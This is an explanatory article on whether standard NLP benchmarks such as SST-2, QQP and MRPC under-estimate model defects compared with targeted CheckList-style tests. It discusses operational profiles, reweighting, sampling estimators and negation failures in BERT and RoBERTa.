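# Do standard NLP benchmarks such as SST-2, QQP and MRPC under-estimate model defects compared with targeted tests?

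## The datasets, the targeted tests and the question

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds software for handling human language. Its researchers have long measured progress with benchmarks, which are public collections of texts with correct answers that anyone can use to score a model. One common benchmark task is sentiment classification, in which a model decides whether the opinion in a text is favourable. The right answer for "This was a good flight" is *positive*. Another is paraphrase detection, in which a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. For example, "How tall is Mount Everest?" and "What is Everest's height?" count as paraphrases because they ask the same question.

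In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) reported that two widely used language models, Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa, got between 5% and 9% of items wrong on SST-2, a sentiment benchmark, and QQP, a benchmark of paired questions. The researchers also wrote short tests of single skills, such as handling a "not", and the models failed a large share of the cases in these tests, sometimes all of them. The benchmarks may under-estimate how defective the models are, or the tests may exaggerate it because the researchers picked odd or mislabelled cases that no user would type. Deciding between these explanations requires looking carefully at what each error rate measures.

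### Three datasets and GLUE

SST-2, QQP and MRPC owe much of their standing to GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of nine English datasets. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, chose existing datasets that researchers already regarded as challenging. Teams ran their models on the test texts and uploaded the predictions to a website, which scored each task and ranked the systems by their average score. The test labels for four of the nine tasks, including QQP, had never been public. The best baseline in 2018 averaged 70 out of 100. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found the human baseline in 23rd place on the leaderboard. Researchers still copy the design. For example, *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) adapts it to Turkish, including the question pairs.

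SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). They built it from 10,662 excerpts of film reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. The excerpts already had labels, but these reflected the verdict of the whole review, which sometimes differed from the sentiment of the excerpt. The paper's supplement gives the example "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine", which was labelled positive because the reviewer had given the film three stars out of five. To collect new labels, the researchers used a parser (software that works out grammatical structure) to split the excerpts into 11,855 sentences and 215,154 phrases, then had three crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate each phrase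 on a 25-position slider from very negative to very positive. The new labels therefore record how readers understood the words, which may differ from what the reviewer meant.

Socher and colleagues dropped the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the data, to get a yes-or-no task. That left 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing. The GLUE version has the same number of validation and test sentences, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, lists 67,349 training items. Since only 6,920 full sentences were available for training, most of those items must be phrases. A model trained on SST-2 therefore learns mostly from phrases but is tested on whole sentences, none of them neutral.

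MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, consists of 5,801 pairs of sentences from online news. Two sentences picked at random almost never mean the same thing, so Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, filtered the pairs before people judged them. They began with some 13 million pairs from clusters of articles about the same events. They kept pairs whose sentences shared at least three words, had similar lengths and differed by more than trivial editing. These filters, together with a requirement that the author be identifiable, left 49,375 pairs. A simple classifier then picked likely paraphrases. Dolan and Brockett set it to accept too many, because they wanted near misses as well as true paraphrases. People then judged 5,801 pairs drawn at random from the 20,574 it accepted.

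Two judges decided whether each pair was "semantically equivalent", and a third broke ties. They accepted 3,900 pairs, or 67%. The standard was loose. In one accepted pair, both sentences report that Charles Prince will succeed a Mr Weill, but only one adds that Prince was Weill's longtime confidant. The judges agreed with each other 84% of the time, which surprised Dolan and Brockett, who had thought the task too ill-defined for such high agreement. They also pointed out that their filters excluded all paraphrases with no words in common.

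QQP, or Quora Question Pairs, comes from the question-and-answer site Quora, which wants a single page for each distinct question. Quora calls paraphrased questions *duplicates*. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (2019) reports 404,290 labelled pairs drawn from 537,933 different questions, with 63% labelled non-duplicate. Many of the non-duplicate pairs are close in wording or topic. For example, one pair listed on Hugging Face combines a question about how a car works with one about how car research and development works.

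That balance is partly an artefact of how Quora built the dataset. In its release note, which survives as Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release*, Quora explained that its first sample contained far too many duplicates, so it added non-duplicates, some of them from lists of "related questions". It warned that the dataset does not represent what people ask on the site. Such sampling can leave traces in the data. *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (2019) found that features reflecting only how the pairs were assembled help to predict QQP's labels. A model can exploit these traces as easily in the held-out data as in the training data, which lowers its error rate without improving its understanding.

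It is less clear who labelled QQP than who labelled the other two datasets. Kaggle, which ran a competition on the data, credited "human experts" in a description that NodePit reproduces, and warned that the labels were noisy. *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation on Semantic Similarity* (2023) found no detailed account of the process and assumes that both people and software did the labelling. It also cites a blind check by Dadashov and colleagues, in which an independent reviewer relabelled 200 pairs and matched Quora's label on 83.5%.

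| | SST-2 | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Sentences and phrases from film reviews | Sentence pairs from online news | Question pairs from Quora |
| Labels | Three crowd workers per phrase | Two judges and a tie-breaker | Poorly documented |
| Training items | 67,349 | about 3,700 | about 364,000 |
| Validation items | 872 | about 400 | about 40,000 |
| Test items | 1,821 | about 1,700 | about 391,000 |
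| Class balance | Roughly even | 67% paraphrases | 63% non-duplicates (differs in the test part) |

The last row matters for reading any score, because a program that answers "paraphrase" to every MRPC pair gets about two thirds of them right. Wang and colleagues therefore also report F1 for MRPC and QQP. F1 combines the share of claimed paraphrases that are real with the share of real paraphrases that the model finds. It does not fully solve the problem, since always answering "paraphrase" gives an F1 of about 80 on MRPC, and the simplest neural baseline in GLUE scored 79.4.

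### Fine-tuning and the held-out error rate

Developers train BERT and RoBERTa in two stages. In pretraining, the network processes a very large amount of ordinary text with some words blanked out, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters so that it gets better at filling the blanks, which requires no human labels. In fine-tuning, developers add a small output layer that produces a probability for each possible label, then continue training on the labelled examples of one task, such as the 67,349 items of SST-2. A BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 only classifies sentiment.

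Developers divide the labelled data into training, validation and test parts. They train the model on the first, use the second to make choices such as how long to train, and keep the third for a final measurement. Where test labels are secret, researchers who want to inspect individual mistakes have to use the validation part.

The held-out error rate is the share of items a model gets wrong in data kept back from training. If a model misclassifies 127 of 1,820 test sentences, its held-out error rate is 7%. Another 1,820 sentences from the same source would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error estimates the size of this variation. For an error rate *e* on *n* independent items, the standard error is the square root of *e*(1 − *e*)/*n*. In this example it is 0.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5.8% to 8.2%. Two models half a point apart on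 SST-2 may therefore be equally good. On QQP's 391,000 test pairs, the standard error at the same error rate is about 0.04 points.

Error rates measured on slices of a benchmark are much less precise. Ribeiro and colleagues found some form of negation in 18% of SST-2's validation sentences, or about 157 of the 872. BERT misclassified 8.5% of that slice, or about 13 sentences, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Only a fraction of those 157 sentences would be available to test how the model handles a particular construction, such as a negation at the end of a sentence.

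The 0.6 points measure only the chance variation from drawing one set of film-review sentences rather than another from the same website, labelled by the same procedure. None of this arithmetic accounts for a change of source.

### Targeted tests

A targeted test is a set of inputs written or generated to probe one behaviour, with the expected output stated. Its failure rate is the share of cases on which the model does not behave as expected.

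SST had a targeted test from the start. Socher and colleagues took 21 positive sentences, wrote a negated version of each, and counted how often a model's prediction changed from positive to negative. For example, they paired "I just loved every minute of this film" with a version in which the speaker didn't like a single minute. A simple classifier based on counting words and word pairs got 83.1% of the ordinary test sentences right and changed its prediction for 4 of the 21 negated ones (19%). The researchers' own neural network got 85.4% of the ordinary sentences right and changed its prediction for 15 of the 21 (71%). Although 21 pairs is a tiny sample, the two models differed by 52 points on negation, compared with about two points on the benchmark.

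GLUE also includes a targeted test, a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples on which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Wang and colleagues selected the examples by hand to cover phenomena such as double negation and quantifiers. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is guessing, their best baseline scored 28 and human annotators scored 80. Because they had picked the examples by hand, they did not expect scores on the set to reflect overall performance. They asked users to compare models on the set, but not to compare categories with each other.

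Ribeiro and colleagues turned the practice into a general method called CheckList, with accompanying software. They borrowed black-box testing, a software engineering technique in which the tester checks a program's output for a given input and ignores how the program works inside. A CheckList is a grid. Each row is a capability, meaning a skill the task needs. The suggested capabilities include vocabulary, negation, names, word order and its effect on who did what, changes over time, and robustness to typing errors. Each column is one of three types of test.

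A minimum functionality test consists of simple labelled examples of one behaviour. For example, a sentiment model should label "I didn't love the food" as negative. The model fails a case when it gives any other label.

An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the model's prediction. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change the predicted sentiment. Ribeiro and colleagues count a failure only when the predicted label changes and the model's probability moves by more than 0.1, which excludes label changes caused by small shifts in probability.

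A directional test changes an input in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive, and the model fails if the positive score rises by more than 0.1. In QQP, the expected result can be a specific label. If England is replaced with Turkey in one of two duplicate questions about England's population, the model should label the pair as non-duplicate.

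Invariance and directional tests need no labels on the original texts, since they check only how predictions relate before and after the change. A tester can therefore run them on raw tweets or customer messages. Minimum functionality tests need an expected answer for every case, and writing hundreds of cases by hand is slow, so testers use templates: sentences with slots that a program fills from word lists. One of CheckList's templates for negation is

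> I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.

Suppose the lists are *didn't* and *can't say I* for the first slot, *love* and *like* for the second, and *food*, *flight* and *service* for the third. The program produces a sentence for every combination, 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 in total, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". All 12 are labelled *negative* because the template should make every sentence negative.

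Longer templates can generate many sentences. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives one that yields sentences like "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight." Its six word lists combine into 864 sentences, all with the same construction. If a model fails 90% of them, that is closer to one finding than to 864. The sampling formula for held-out error doesn't help here, because the sentences were not sampled from a population, and whoever wrote the template determined the share of difficult cases. The sentence about Brazil is also one that few passengers would write, though it is grammatical.

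### What "under-estimate" can mean

A benchmark can under-estimate a model's defects in three different senses.

A benchmark may miss a kind of defect altogether. Every MRPC pair has at least three words in common, so a model's inability to recognise a paraphrase in wholly different words doesn't lower its MRPC score. A tester can show such a gap with only a few clear, repeatable failures on correctly labelled examples of a kind that the benchmark lacks.

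A benchmark may contain a kind of input and still understate how often the model fails on it. SST-2 has many sentences with negation, and BERT's 8.5% error on them looks low, yet the model failed simple negation tests. A review can include the word "not" without its sentiment depending on that word, so a model that handles negation poorly can still classify the review correctly. The dispute here is about how often the model fails, and the answer depends on whether the negations in the test or those in the benchmark are the fairer sample of the skill.

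A benchmark may also understate how often a model will fail in use, depending on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in that use. Suppose a model has a 7% held-out error rate and also fails on every sentence with some construction absent from the benchmark. If one user sentence in a thousand has that construction, the true error rate is about 7.1%, so the benchmark's estimate is nearly right even though it missed a whole kind of defect. If one in ten has it, the true rate is above 16%.

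A high failure rate on a template test can thus prove that a benchmark misses a defect, but it doesn't measure how often users will meet that defect. Testing on newly collected text can reveal a worse overall error rate without identifying the defect responsible. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the other two, so each study has to be judged against all three.

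## What each kind of error rate can estimate

An error rate depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the model. To see how, sort the inputs into kinds, such as plain sentences and sentences with a negation. Let *w* stand for the share of inputs that belong to a kind, and *f* for the model's failure rate on that kind. The overall error rate is a weighted sum over the kinds:

> *E* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

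The shares add up to 1. A benchmark, a suite of targeted tests and a company's incoming messages have different shares, so the same model can have a different error rate on each, and all three error rates can be correct.

Suppose a sentiment model handles plain sentences, negations and "before/after" pairs, which contrast a past opinion with a present one ("I used to avoid this airline, but now I love it").

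| Kind of input | Failure rate | Share in benchmark | Share in targeted suite | Share in one user's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | 4% | 80% | one third | 62% |
| Negation | 8% | 18% | one third | 18% |
| Before/after pair | 90% | 2% | one third | 20% |
| **Overall error rate** | | **6.4%** | **34%** | **21.9%** |

The benchmark figure is 0.80 × 4% + 0.18 × 8% + 0.02 × 90% = 6.4%. Before/after pairs add only 1.8 points to it because they make up 2% of the benchmark. They add 18 points to the user's error rate. The user might be an airline whose customers often write about whether the service has improved. For this user, the benchmark figure is too low by a factor of 3.4, and the suite's is too high by a factor of 1.6. The numbers are hypothetical, but the share of negations and the failure rate on them are close to what Ribeiro and colleagues reported for BERT on SST-2.

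Software engineers have used this arithmetic for decades, with the operational profile supplying the shares. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) expresses the probability of failure in use as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which the program fails. Grouping those inputs into kinds gives the formula above. The paper defines reliability as the probability of getting through *N* inputs without a failure, which is (1 − *E*) to the power *N* if the inputs are independent. The model in the example has a 51% chance of classifying ten texts in a row correctly at the benchmark's error rate, but only an 8% chance at the user's error rate.

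### Converting one error rate into another

A tester who has measured the failure rate on each kind can put any user's shares into the formula. This is called reweighting. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives a version for neural networks trained elsewhere, such as an image classifier that a hospital wants to try on its own patients. The hospital sorts its unlabelled images into groups and labels a few from each. It then averages the groups' accuracies, weighting each by the group's share of all the images.

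A test suite's overall error rate is not enough to predict the error rate in ordinary use. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, suggested dividing the failure rate in testing by a "testing compression" factor. In their example, the test cases produced failures twice as fast as ordinary use would, so they halved the failure rate in testing to predict the rate in the field. For the airline, the factor would be 34 / 21.9, or about 1.6. But the factor changes with the model. If developers cut the failure rate on before/after pairs from 90% to 9%, the suite's error rate would fall to 7% and the airline's to 5.7%, whereas the old factor would give 4.5% for the airline.

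Reweighting fails when the tests contain no cases of one kind. If the benchmark had no before/after pairs, the other two kinds would account for 3.9 points of the airline's error rate, and the remaining fifth of its texts could add anything from 0 to 20 points. No choice of weights narrows that range, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*.

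A handful of cases is only a little better. A 2% share of SST-2's 872 validation sentences would be about 17 sentences, and a 90% failure rate measured on 17 sentences has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This uncertainty hardly affects the benchmark's overall error rate, where the weight is 0.02, but it contributes about 1.5 points of uncertainty to the airline's, where the weight is 0.20.

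Often nobody knows the shares. In the example, each percentage point shifted from plain sentences to before/after pairs raises the error rate by 0.86 points, so a company that knows only that its share of such pairs is between 2% and 20% can only estimate its error rate as between 6.4% and 21.9%. Zhao recommends reporting such a range when the evidence doesn't support a single profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the profile as a set of weights on types of task, such as legal reasoning and coding. Zhao reports that in that paper's evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 90.9% of one reading-comprehension test set right and 55.2% of another. A user with nine tasks like the first set for every one like the second would see an error rate of about 13%, and a user with the reverse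 mix would see about 41%. These mixes are also illustrations, since no one had measured how often real users bring either type of task.

Reweighting works only if the model's failure rate on a kind of input is the same wherever that kind occurs. This condition matters a great deal for tests like CheckList's, because a label such as "negation" covers many constructions. Suppose 95% of the negations in a benchmark are easy ones that the model gets wrong 4% of the time, and 5% are hard ones that it gets wrong 84% of the time. The benchmark's failure rate on negation is then 8%, while a template that produces only the hard construction gives 84%. Both figures are correct for the sentences they cover, but using either in the formula as "the failure rate on negation" will give a wrong estimate for a user with a different mix of easy and hard negations.

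Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. To estimate how often the model fails in use, a tester would also need to know how often people use each format.

### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Software engineers have long argued about whether testers should look for failures or imitate ordinary use. Frankl and colleagues call these approaches debug testing and operational testing. A debug tester picks the inputs most likely to make the program fail, so that developers can fix it. An operational tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs in ordinary use. The share of operational tests that fail directly estimates the failure rate in use. Frankl and colleagues write that when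 tests are chosen in any other way, the share that fail bears "no necessary relation" to the failure rate in use.

The best-known evidence on how far they can differ comes from Ed Adams, who traced the failure reports for nine widely used IBM products in a study published in 1984. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, grouped his data by how often a fault would make the software fail:

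| Average time between failures (years of use) | Share of fixes | Share of failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column is another weighted sum, with each class's share of fixes divided by its time between failures and the results scaled to add up to 100%. The two classes of fault that cause failures least often accounted for 61.6% of the fixes but 2.9% of the failures, while the two that cause them most often accounted for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. By Zhao's arithmetic, a program with a hundred faults that each cause a failure every 5,000 years is ten times as reliable as a program with one fault that causes a failure every five years.

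Cobb and Mills concluded that testers should run software the way its users do. They calculated that this lengthens the time between failures 21 times as effectively as coverage testing, which tries to exercise every path through the code. The calculation depends on their assumption that coverage testing is as likely to find a rare failure as a frequent one. Frankl and colleagues dropped that assumption and found that neither method is better in general.

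In their model, a program has several failure regions, each a set of inputs that one fix would put right. They preferred this term to "fault" because two programmers can repair the same failures with quite different changes, which makes it unclear how many faults there were. All the failures from a template belong to one region if a single change to the training data would cure them. Each region has a failure rate *q*, the probability that an input from ordinary use falls in it, and a detection rate *d*, the probability that a debug test does. If developers fix every region that a test hits, the expected failure probability after *T* debug tests is the sum, over all regions, of

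> *q* × (1 − *d*)ᵀ

The formula for operational testing is the same, with *q* in place of *d*. Debug testing does better when testers have a good sense of where the large regions are, and can do worse otherwise.

In one of the paper's examples, a program has one large failure region with a failure rate of 1% and five small ones with 0.1% each. The developers want to reduce the total failure rate from 1.5% to 1% and can run six tests. Operational testing has a 6% chance of reaching that target. A debug tester aims one test at each region, with a 50% chance of hitting each small region and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. This tester has a 97% chance of finding something to fix but only a 4% chance of reaching the target, because that requires fixing either the large region or all five small ones. Frankl and colleagues call the extreme case the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers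 keep finding and fixing failures but users notice no improvement.

Operational testing has the opposite weakness, since it seldom includes rare inputs. If one sentence in a thousand contains a certain construction, there is a 42% chance that a random sample the size of SST-2's validation set will not include it. Frankl and colleagues accept that when software must almost never fail, only debug testing might remove the last failures, even though it cannot show that they are gone.

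Zhao applies the distinction to language models, citing CheckList as a particularly explicit example of testing to discover behaviour. Zhao considers benchmarks of deliberately difficult tasks closer to debug testing than to reliability assessment.

The held-out error rate on SST-2 does not estimate reliability for most users. The test items are sampled from a definite source, as in operational testing, but they represent the inputs of someone who classifies sentences from film reviews and never encounters a neutral one. QQP, with its added non-duplicates, is even less representative of real use. A reliability claim in Zhao's sense must specify the users, define a failure and include the statistical uncertainty. Zhao imagines a company that will accept a customer-support model only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure. If the estimated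 rate is 1.8% but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, the company should not accept the model yet.

Li and colleagues doubt that debug testing makes much sense for neural networks. A developer can't trace a wrong prediction to a faulty line of code, and a model that generalises instead of memorising its training data will get some predictions wrong. This is a fair objection to collecting isolated errors, but a weaker one when a model fails on nearly every sentence built from a template, because developers can learn from that pattern what kind of training example to add.

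### Looking for failures while estimating their frequency

One set of tests can serve both purposes if the tester knows each input's chance of selection. Suppose a company has 1,000 unlabelled customer messages and can label only 200. Its model is unsure about 100 of them. The company draws messages at random, allowing repeats, and makes each doubtful message nine times as likely to be drawn as any other, so about half of the 200 draws come from the doubtful group. It finds 50 failures in 100 draws from the doubtful group and 2 in the other 100 draws.

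The raw failure rate is 26%, far higher than the rate across all the messages. To correct it, the company gives each failure a weight of 1/(*Np*), where *N* is the number of messages in the pool and *p* is the message's chance of selection on a single draw. A failure on a doubtful message then counts as 0.2, and a failure on any other message counts as 1.8. The estimate is (50 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.8) / 200 = 6.8%. A simple random sample of 200 would have given the same estimate on average, but the developers would have had about 14 failures to study instead of 52.

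This is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. It is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions equals the true failure rate, because a message with selection chance *p* is drawn in proportion to *p* and weighted in proportion to 1/*p*, and the two factors cancel. The estimate is sensitive to failures that the tester did not expect. One more failure among the confident messages would have raised it from 6.8% to 7.7%.

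Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, built a more elaborate version called DeepEST. It draws the first input at random. For each later draw, it uses suspicion weights with probability 0.8 and picks at random from the remaining inputs with probability 0.2. The weights are based on signs of likely failure, such as low confidence or a large distance from the training data. Once DeepEST has drawn a suspicious input, the weights favour other suspicious ones, to try to find a cluster of failures. The random draws keep every remaining input's chance of selection above zero, which the correction requires.

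At each step, DeepEST estimates the failure rate of the whole pool as

> (failures found so far + *y*/*q*) / *N*

where *y* is 1 if the new input fails and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is the chance that this input had of selection at that step, and *N* is the size of the pool. The term *y*/*q* estimates the number of failures among the inputs not yet drawn. The final estimate is the average over all the steps.

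Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five image classifiers, each with a pool of 10,000 images. They drew 200 images per experiment and repeated each experiment 30 times. One network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 132 of its 10,000 images. Random sampling found 2.8 of these failures on average, and the version of DeepEST that uses confidence found 65. Their headline result, that DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing methods, fits only the three most accurate networks. On the least accurate network, which misclassified 30% of its images, the confidence version found 131 failures and random sampling found 57.

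Finding the most failures did not give the best accuracy estimates. On one network, the confidence version's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true accuracy) was about seven times that of random sampling. A version that combines confidence with distance from the training data was a better compromise. It found roughly two to nine times as many failures as random sampling, and its estimates were more precise on three networks and less precise on two. Random sampling can also give poor estimates for very accurate models. With a small sample from the most accurate network, it found no failures in 18 of the 30 repetitions and so estimated the accuracy at 100%.

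In *DeepSample*, the same researchers (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) later compared eight sampling methods, five of them new. One of the eight is the simple weighting scheme from the customer-message example. Another randomly splits the pool into as many groups as there are tests, then draws one input from each group, preferring suspicious ones. They report that the new methods beat the older ones, including DeepEST, in almost all the settings they tried.

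The correction can't be applied to the failure rate of an existing template suite, because it needs a pool of real inputs and a known chance of selection for each. We don't know what chance "I can't say I like the service" had of entering a CheckList suite, or how often customers write it. A company could instead apply the method to its own messages, using the results of template tests to decide which ones the model seems likely to get wrong. DeepEST's experiments all used images, so it is hard to predict from them how well this would work.

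### Test sets made only of failures

In adversarial data collection, crowd workers interact with a model and write examples meant to make it fail. The test set generally includes only the examples the model gets wrong, which gives everything it gets right a weight of zero in the weighted sum.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that absolute scores on a test set built from a model's mistakes are meaningless as a measure of what a model can do. The model whose mistakes were used will score zero, whether it fails on half of all inputs or on one in a million. Similar models will also do badly, whatever their ability. Even a careful person could score zero, because annotators often disagree on matters of judgement and someone could build a test set entirely from items on which that person differed from the majority.

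Bowman found papers that draw broader conclusions from adversarially collected test sets than those sets can support. For example, Talmor and colleagues cited results on one such set to support the claim that language models ignore negation. The set could show that a model gets some negations wrong, but not that it ignores negation in general.

Despite this argument, adversarial sets are still useful for finding faults, because a correctly labelled failure is real however the tester found it. Bowman grants that these sets help researchers understand the limits of models and training data. The argument also does not apply directly to most template tests. If a tester writes a template and its expected answers before running the model, the model can pass every case, so its failure rate is evidence of how well it handles that construction. But if the tester tries fifty templates, drops the forty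 that the model handles well and publishes the other ten, the average failure rate over those ten depends partly on how hard the tester searched for failures.

Bowman treats the ranking of models as a largely separate question. An adversarial set is unfair to the model that the crowd workers attacked. Suppose that model fails on 5% of ordinary inputs, a rival fails on 10%, and their errors are unrelated. On a test set made from the first model's failures, the first model scores 0% and the rival about 90%, even though the rival is worse on ordinary inputs. Comparing models that weren't used to select the examples is safer, but one that resembles the attacked model will still rank too low.

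## Template tests on models trained on SST-2 and QQP

Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT-base and RoBERTa-base models, fine-tuned on SST-2 and on QQP, with a CheckList suite for each task. They also ran the sentiment suite on three commercial services. This table shows some of their published failure rates, including low ones, next to each model's held-out error rate.

| Task | Test, with an example | BERT | RoBERTa |
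|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** | **Held-out error rate** | **7.3%** | **5.2%** |
| | Plain sentiment words: "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| | Negated negative word: "The food is not poor." | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| | Change over time: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| | Negated positive, neutral words between: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 74.0% | 30.2% |
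| | Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| | Neutral sentences: "That is a private aircraft." | 94.6% | 81.8% |
| **QQP** | **Held-out error rate** | **8.9%** | **8.7%** |
| | Same pair, question order swapped | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| | Simple negation: becoming "a biased person" or one "who is not biased" | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| | Before/after: eating before 10pm or after 10pm | 98.0% | 34.4% |
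| | Before/after becoming: life before or after becoming an agent | 100.0% | 0.0% |

BERT and RoBERTa differ by only 0.2 points on QQP, but BERT fails every case of the test about life before and after becoming something, while RoBERTa fails none. The benchmark score doesn't reflect that difference.

The failure rate for swapped questions is small, but it may be the most reliable number in the table. The order of two questions can't affect whether they are duplicates, so if a model changes its answer when they are swapped, one of its answers must be wrong, whatever the correct label is. BERT changed its answer on 4.4% of pairs. Averaged over both orders, this is 2.2 percentage points of error, about a quarter of BERT's held-out error rate if the pairs are typical of QQP. The held-out error rate already includes such mistakes but doesn't distinguish them from other errors.

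### Two error rates for negation

BERT is 91.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.9% on the SST-2 validation sentences that contain a negation, yet BERT fails 74.0% and 84.8% of the cases in two of the template tests. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded from this contrast that performance on the original dataset can be misleading.

Both can be true, partly because a sentence can contain a negation that hardly matters. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) called a negation important if removing it would change the correct answer, and checked the validation data by hand. In SST-2, 63% of the negated sentences had only unimportant negations. For example, one reviewer complains that a director's determination to immerse the viewer in "sheer, unrelenting wretchedness is exhausting", and the sentence would still be negative without the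 "un-". In a sample of 1,000 negated QQP items, 97.4% would have kept their label if the negation were removed.

Hossain and colleagues then scored a fine-tuned RoBERTa on the two groups separately. On SST-2, its F1 was 0.95 where the negation was unimportant and 0.86 where it was important. On QQP, the figures were 0.92 and 0.73, though the second is based on only about 26 items. If F1 is close to accuracy here, RoBERTa misclassifies around 14% of the SST-2 sentences with important negation, which is between its failure rates on the two template tests, 7.2% and 30.2%. So for RoBERTa, the benchmark and the templates roughly agree if we count only these sentences.

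That explanation alone can't account for the size of BERT's gap. BERT gets about 13 of the 157 negated sentences wrong. If it failed on 84.8% of benchmark sentences structured like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the 157 could include at most 16 of them, even if it got all the others right. So the construction must be uncommon in SST-2, or BERT must do better on it in real reviews than in the template.

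BERT fails 13.2% of cases when "not" stands right beside the word it modifies, as in "The food is not poor", so it is also too broad to say that BERT fails on simple negation. Its failure rates are high when other words separate the two or when the negation comes last. One plausible reason is that BERT partly adds up positive and negative words. A model that did this would get the sentence about the plane wrong, because "awful" and "wasn't" both lean negative. It would correctly label "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", a sentence from SST-2 in which the negation is important by Hossain and colleagues' definition.

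Users' text may contain negation more often than SST-2 or QQP does. Hossain and colleagues found negation in 16.0% of sentences in SST-2, compared with 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences in general English, depending on the source. They found it in 8.1% of questions in QQP, compared with 15.8% to 20.2% of questions in general English.

### Possible flaws in the tests

Ribeiro and colleagues state that their published sentiment table is a subset of tests with high failure rates, so an average over its rows would not represent the full suite. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, avoided this selection by running a BERT-base model on the full released suites. They report the harmonic mean of benchmark accuracy and the average pass rate over all tests. For sentiment, this score was 72.94 with an SST-2 accuracy of 91.74%, which implies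 an average pass rate of 60.5%. The same calculation gives about 63% for QQP. BERT therefore fails around 39% of sentiment cases and 37% of QQP cases when every test counts equally. Selective reporting did not create the gap between benchmark accuracy and pass rate, though the size of the gap still depends on which tests were written.

Part of that 39% is unrelated to language skills. SST-2 labels text only as positive or negative, but the sentiment suite also includes neutral sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if its positive probability was between 1/3 and 2/3. Training on two labels does little to make a model produce such values, and Luz de Araujo and Roth found that BERT's average confidence on the suite was 0.97. High failure rates were therefore almost inevitable, both on neutral sentences (94.6%) and on negated neutral ones such as "This aircraft is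 not private" (98.4%). As Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, the cause is SST-2's lack of neutral text. That gap would matter to an airline, but the failures aren't evidence that BERT misreads "not".

This problem does not affect the two negation tests with separated words. The correct label is *negative* in one and either *positive* or *neutral* in the other, so a two-label model can pass both.

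High confidence also makes some tests too easy. One directional test puts "I used to think" in front of a statement, and the model passes if it does not become more confident. A model that is already almost certain has little room to become more confident, so a low failure rate is weak evidence of skill. Luz de Araujo and Roth add that confidence is a poor measure of sentiment strength, because a model can also be unsure about a sentence that is merely difficult.

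The models were trained on film reviews and the tests are short sentences about airlines, but neither the topic nor the brevity is enough to cause the failures on negation. In the table, BERT and RoBERTa fail 0.0% and 0.2% of plain sentences such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary", which are just as short and on the same subject. Odd constructions might still cause the failures. Few people write "given it's a Tuesday" in the middle of an opinion about a pilot, and BERT may be struggling with the interruption more than with the negation. This is less of a concern for QQP, since many of the tests alter real Quora questions. Swapping two neighbouring letters in one of these questions changed BERT's answer in 18.2% of cases.

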